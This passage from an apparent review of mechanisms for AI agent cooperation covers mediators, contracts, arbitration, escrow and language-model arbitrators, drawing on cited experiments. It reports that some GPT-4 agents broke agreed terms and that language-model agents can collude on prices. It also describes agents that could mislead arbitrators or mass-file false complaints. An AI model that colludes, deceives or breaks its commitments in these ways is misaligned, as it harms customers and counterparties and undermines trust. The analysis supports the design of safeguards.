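Contracts helped less in a game where agents pick apples that grow back faster if other apples are nearby. A penalty for picking apples in sparse areas raised the total harvest by 33 per cent and made the apples last 18 rounds instead of 13. Some GPT-4 agents agreed to the penalty but picked those apples anyway and were penalised. Agents did worse when they could set more of the terms, such as how long a contract lasted and who was party to it. Yan and colleagues also ran a version in which only half of the agents could use contracts. Those agents earned more than the rest, who responded by harvesting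 more aggressively.

More recent agents can negotiate their own terms in ordinary language. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, placed two agents on a board of coloured squares, where moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it fails. The agents may negotiate a contract before they start, and if they can't agree within eight turns, they play without one.

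On some of the boards, one agent can reach the goal alone and the other needs help, which shows how a good fallback affects the terms of a contract. Each agent starts with 16 chips, and the shortest route takes six steps. If the independent agent can take such a route alone, it scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70. Giving the other agent a chip lowers this to 65, so it should refuse any contract that gives it less than 5 points in return. If the dependent agent needs only that one chip, its score rises from 0 to 75. If the independent agent received 10 points for the chip, it would end with 75 and the dependent agent with 65, so both would be better off.

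Wyse and colleagues found that agents performed poorly on asymmetric boards, but negotiated contracts could improve on ordinary trading. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model would persuade a weaker one to accept bad terms. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tests mediators, contracts and other mechanisms in a marketplace with several goods. It addresses a related risk by including attackers whose instructions the researchers optimised.

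### What the mechanisms take for granted

Even a well-designed mediator does not rule out universal defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a mediator, a player who is certain that the other will defect gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so two defectors have no reason to change. Contracts have the same weakness when players decide whether to sign, because a player gains nothing by signing if the other is going to refuse. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation is a possible outcome between rational players under both mechanisms, but they acknowledge that universal defection is too.

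This may not matter much in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that the other player will delegate, delegating is better on average. It matters more in the Traveler's Dilemma. Suppose the mediator names 2 for a lone client and the other seller names 5 on its own. The client gets 4, but it could have got 6 by naming 4 itself. No mediator in that game or the Trust Game can make delegating the best move in every case, so agents need some idea of what the others will do.

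The calculations also assume that the mediator always follows its rule. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma it fails its client one time in ten, and the client then gets 0. A player who does not delegate would get 1. Delegating would yield 1.8 on average if the other player also delegates, but 0.9 if the other player defects. A player should then delegate only if the chance that the other will do so is above 11 per cent. A mediator that secretly favoured some clients could do much more harm.

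Contracts depend on someone collecting the payments. With a penalty of 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is the better move only if the defector pays more than half the time. A larger penalty can make up for unreliable enforcement, but not if the defector has no money or has closed its account. Tewolde and colleagues enforced every contract automatically. In the experiments by Wyse and colleagues, another language model interpreted the agreements, and under some of the contracts, an agent that couldn't hand over a chip it owed scored 0. When the parties disagree about whether someone broke the terms, they may need a ruling.

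The games in the comparison are also small. Each has at most three players, everyone knows all the payoffs, and a contract only has to cover two to four possible moves. Even in the Stag Hunt, a simple coordination game, contracts seemed to confuse the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which did worse with contracts than with the other mechanisms.

### When cooperation is collusion

The scores count only the players' payoffs. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers who both name a price of 5 earn 10 together and receive the top score for cooperation. If they both name 2, they earn 4 together and score 0. But if the extra 6 comes from their customers, the higher price creates no new value, and customers who stop buying because of it also lose out. A seller that refuses the contract and undercuts the other counts as a free-rider in the game, although its refusal helps the customers.

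The contract between the coconut sellers penalises high prices. A contract between sellers in the Traveler's Dilemma would work in the same way but would have to penalise low prices. A mediator could likewise run a cartel if it charged high prices only when every seller had delegated to it. The features that deter free-riding on a public good would then deter price competition.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion of this kind. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that other researchers have already shown that language-model agents can collude in simulated financial societies. A marketplace operator could consider customers' losses when deciding which mediators to allow, and could refuse to enforce contracts that fix prices. The operator would need to know how the agents' moves affect people outside the agreement, which it cannot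 learn from the agents' own payoffs.

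## Arbitration after a dispute

A mediator chooses actions for the agents, and a contract sets payments before anyone acts, but an arbitrator does nothing until someone complains. In a sale, for example, the seller has by then delivered the goods or failed to. A ruling can move money between the parties, but it can prevent a breach only if they expect it when they decide how to act. The arbitrator also needs evidence of what they did.

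### When a ruling deters cheating

Suppose a seller gains 1 by breaking a deal. If the buyer complains, the arbitrator rules against a guilty seller with probability q, and the seller then pays the buyer a penalty F. Breaking the deal then yields 1 − qF on average, so the prospect of a ruling deters it if qF is above 1. If q is 0.8, F has to be above 1.25.

This works only if cheated buyers file complaints. If filing costs c, they gain by filing only if qF is above c. If the fee is higher than qF, honest buyers stop complaining and cheating goes unpunished again. The same happens if the marketplace keeps the penalty, because each buyer would then prefer to leave the complaining to others.

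Arbitrators also make mistakes. Let w be the probability that a ruling goes against an honest seller. A buyer that received everything it paid for can then make money from a false complaint if wF is above c. To encourage true complaints and discourage false ones, the fee has to satisfy

$$wF < c < qF$$

With q = 0.8 and w = 0.1, the average gains are:

| Penalty F | Filing fee c | Seller's gain from cheating | Cheated buyer's gain from filing | Gain from a false complaint | Result |
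|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | Cheating pays |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.1 | −0.3 | Honesty pays |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.4 | −1.8 | Nobody files, so cheating pays |
| 10 | 0.5 | −7 | 7.5 | 0.5 | False complaints pay |

In the last row, an honest seller loses 1 on average whenever a buyer files a false complaint. A seller that earns less than that from an honest sale does better to stay out of the market, so a harsh penalty can drive away honest traders. If buyers complain whatever the seller does, the expected penalty is wF for an honest seller and qF for a cheating one. The penalty then deters cheating only if (q − w)F is above 1, which is impossible if the arbitrator can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones.

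If the loser must refund the winner's fee, the marketplace can choose from a much wider range of fees. With F = 2, the range is about 0.22 to 8, instead of 0.2 to 1.6, because buyers with a good case usually get the fee back. They would still need enough money to pay it upfront.

A buyer can also make money from a false complaint without a ruling, by settling with the seller. Suppose F is 2, filing costs 0.1 and defending a case costs the seller 0.5. If the case goes ahead, the buyer gains 0.1 on average and the seller loses 0.7, so both would prefer any settlement between 0.1 and 0.7. A software agent could make this profitable on a large scale by filing thousands of complaints at almost no cost.

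### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

Many disputes are about an amount, such as the refund for a half-finished job. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can award whatever seems fair. In final-offer arbitration, each party submits a proposal and the arbitrator must choose one of the two.

The common objection to conventional arbitration is that it makes parties less willing to settle, which economists call the chilling effect. If a buyer demands a refund of 80, the seller offers 20 and the arbitrator splits the difference, the buyer gets 50. If the buyer had lowered its demand to 60 during the negotiation, it would have got only 40.

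In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one party's proposal and cannot split the difference. As Bloom explains, each party then has to weigh its chance of winning against the amount it would win, which should lead a risk-averse party to make concessions. But the proposals may still be far apart. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) uses a model in which the arbitrator's idea of a fair payment is, for example, equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 300. The arbitrator picks the proposal closer to it. If the parties propose 50 and 300, the average award is 175. If the claimant lowers its demand to 250, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent, but the average award falls to 170. A claimant that cares only about the average should therefore stay at 300.

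An arbitrator may discourage settlement even if nobody can influence it, because the parties lose less by failing to agree when someone else will then divide the money.

### What happens to settlement in experiments

Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, tested this with people who bargained over a sum of money. Without arbitration, a pair that failed to agree (a dispute) lost the whole sum. With arbitration, a computer set the award, using the same distribution of "fair" outcomes in every system.

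Disputes were much rarer without arbitration. Dorobiala and colleagues found that final-offer arbitration did not remove this chilling effect, and that its dispute rate was about 10 percentage points higher than that of comparable conventional arbitration. Under conventional arbitration, disputes were less common when awards varied more, which suggests that some people settled to avoid the risk.

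Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, found a difference of similar size between bargaining with and without conventional arbitration. Fifty pairs of students each divided 100 chips in 12 rounds. In half of the pairs, both players got nothing if they failed to agree. In the other half, an automated arbitrator awarded each of them 45 chips on average. Refusing an equal split therefore cost a player about 5 chips with arbitration and 50 without it. The last two columns follow from the dispute rates:

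| | Disputes, rounds 1–6 | Disputes, rounds 7–12 | Chips per pair, rounds 1–6 | Chips per pair, rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrator | 18.0% | 6.7% | 82 | 93 |
| Arbitrator | 36.7% | 22.0% | 96 | 98 |

Pairs with an arbitrator had more disputes but ended up with more chips, because each dispute destroyed far fewer of them. That advantage would disappear in the later rounds if each arbitration cost the pair more than about 20 chips. It would probably also shrink over time, since pairs without an arbitrator learned to agree faster. Their dispute rate fell by 63 per cent from the first half of the experiment to the second, compared with 40 per cent for pairs with an arbitrator. Bolton and Katok call the slower learning under arbitration a narcotic effect, though it was statistically significant in only two of their three estimates.

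Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, also found that every form of arbitration increased disputes among 48 pairs, and that conventional arbitration increased them least. Dickinson attributes this to both parties being too optimistic about the ruling. If a buyer expects an award of 60 and the seller expects to pay 40, no refund satisfies both unless avoiding the cost or risk of arbitration is worth the difference of 20 to them.

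The arbitrators in these experiments were computers that ignored the parties' offers, so nobody could gain by holding out in the hope that the arbitrator would split the difference. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, objects that this design removes the problem final-offer arbitration is meant to solve. Without arbitration, about 10 per cent of negotiations ended in dispute. With human arbitrators, the rate rose to a third under conventional arbitration but only slightly above 10 per cent under final-offer arbitration.

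The timing of final offers also affects the dispute rate. When Dorobiala and colleagues let parties keep negotiating after submitting their final offers, as the American Arbitration Association's default rules do, the dispute rate was 4 percentage points lower than under conventional arbitration. It was 15 points higher when parties had to stop negotiating before submitting their offers, as in most earlier experiments. A marketplace that uses final-offer arbitration should therefore show each side the other's proposal and give them time to settle. It could also begin with a non-binding recommendation, which reduced disputes in experiments that Dickinson (2014) reviews in *Alternative dispute resolution*.

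Most of these experiments start with a fixed sum to divide, so they measure willingness to settle and can't show whether arbitration prevents cheating. *The contractual dispute resolution game* (Corgnet, Gächter and Hernán-González, 2025) comes closer to testing this. A buyer and seller sign a contract, the seller's costs then rise or fall, and an arbitrator sets the price if they cannot agree on a new one. The seller can still break the contract afterwards and pay a penalty. For example, if the price is 10 and the cost rises from 6 to 9, an arbitrator who can verify the cost raises the price to 13, which preserves the seller's profit of 4. Buyers and sellers produced more total value when the arbitrator could always verify the cost than when the arbitrator could do so only 20 per cent of the time.

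This seems to conflict with Ashenfelter and colleagues' finding that unpredictable awards reduce disputes, but parties can settle more often without cooperating more. An unpredictable arbitrator may frighten both parties into settling, including an honest party that should have won. Unpredictability also brings q and w closer together, which weakens deterrence.

Arbitration can create a new social dilemma. In *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl studied 18 years of final-offer arbitration cases in New Jersey. Parties did significantly better if they hired an expert such as a lawyer, but the benefit vanished if the other side hired one too, and both sides still had to pay their experts. AI agents could face the same problem if a more expensive model argues a case better.

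### Evidence and escrow in agent protocols

Developers have begun to build the records that a ruling would need. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed "mandates" that record what a user authorised and what is in the shopping cart. Its specification also describes how to combine these with receipts in a dispute. However, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a signed cart does not prove that the purchase matched the user's request. If a user asks for a refundable ticket and the agent buys a non-refundable one, the signatures help the airline show that it sold what the agent ordered, but they don't settle whether the user or the agent's developer should bear the loss.

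The same paper describes RAILS, a specification that grades evidence and bars any financially significant settlement based on evidence below a set grade. A stricter standard should prevent wrong rulings, but it also lets more cheaters escape, so it works best with larger penalties. For example, if a stricter standard cut w from 0.1 to 0.02 and q from 0.8 to 0.4, a penalty of 2 would no longer deter cheating, but a penalty of 3 would. A false complaint would then yield only 0.06 before the fee, compared with 0.2 under the looser standard.

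Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the job is done, ensures there is money to recover. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two ways for agents to receive payments made with x402, a payment protocol. In one, the money goes directly to the agent doing the work. In the other, a program on a blockchain holds the money and later releases it, minus fees for the platform and for an evaluator, an agent that checks the work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that a compromised evaluator can approve fraudulent work or reject good work.

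Escrow can also change who is able to cheat. If it releases the money only when both parties confirm, a buyer can keep the goods and refuse to confirm, and the honest seller then has to complain. If it pays the seller automatically unless the buyer objects by a deadline, the buyer has to complain instead, so the deadline must leave enough time to discover a fault.

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) sets out a more complete system for purchases with delayed delivery and refunds. Escrow holds the payment, and an operator releases or cancels it after checking evidence of delivery. The seller's order or booking system determines whether the purchase was delivered and how much the buyer can get back. That may be enough for a cancelled hotel booking with fixed refund terms, but in a dispute over quality it gives the seller control of the main evidence. An optional arbiter can resolve a challenge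 within a set period.

Other designs cover only part of the process. *AESP* (2026) produces a commitment record that both agents sign but leaves escrow to another system. If an agent tries to do something that breaks its user's rules, a human has 30 minutes by default to approve, reject or change the action. This review can prevent a bad deal, but it doesn't settle disputes about deals already made. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes tracing what agents do, judging violations automatically and barring agents from later tasks if they fail to provide valid records.

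### Language models as arbitrators

Language models may be able to make some of these rulings cheaply. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined disputes on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. When traders dispute an outcome, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. Advanced language models with access to public information closely matched the voters' final rulings.

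Matching the voters doesn't prove that the rulings were correct. The evidence was also public. In a private dispute, the two agents would supply much of the evidence themselves and would have reason to mislead the arbitrator. The models could not predict from a market's rules whether a dispute would arise, because disputes came mostly from late or conflicting information about events. Clearer contracts may therefore prevent fewer disputes than one would hope.

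In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play both the parties and the mediators in more than 14,000 simulations based on 330 real civil disputes from China. Unlike mediators that act on agents' behalf, these only propose settlements, which the parties can refuse. Legal experts compared simulated and human mediation in 20 disputes and mostly saw no difference. When they had a preference, they more often favored the models for preliminary solutions and the humans for awareness of fairness. Every simulation starts with a dispute, so the study can't show whether the prospect of mediation would prevent disputes.

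In *Agoran* (2025), a marketplace design for mobile networks, a language model checks agents' messages for signs of manipulation or collusion while they negotiate. It can issue a warning or a fine that temporarily reduces an agent's influence. These penalties apply only to what agents write before a deal, so an agent whose messages pass the check could still fail to deliver what it agreed to.

These projects show that developers can build escrow, dispute rules and automated judges. No known controlled experiment has tested whether AI agents break fewer deals when an arbitrator is available. Such a test could have the same agents trade with no arbitrator, with an accurate one and with an inaccurate one, and vary the filing fee. Researchers would need to count broken deals, true and false complaints, and declined trades, and measure the total payoff after fees. Counting only complaints would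 be misleading, because a market could have none either because sellers are honest or because cheated buyers can't afford to file.
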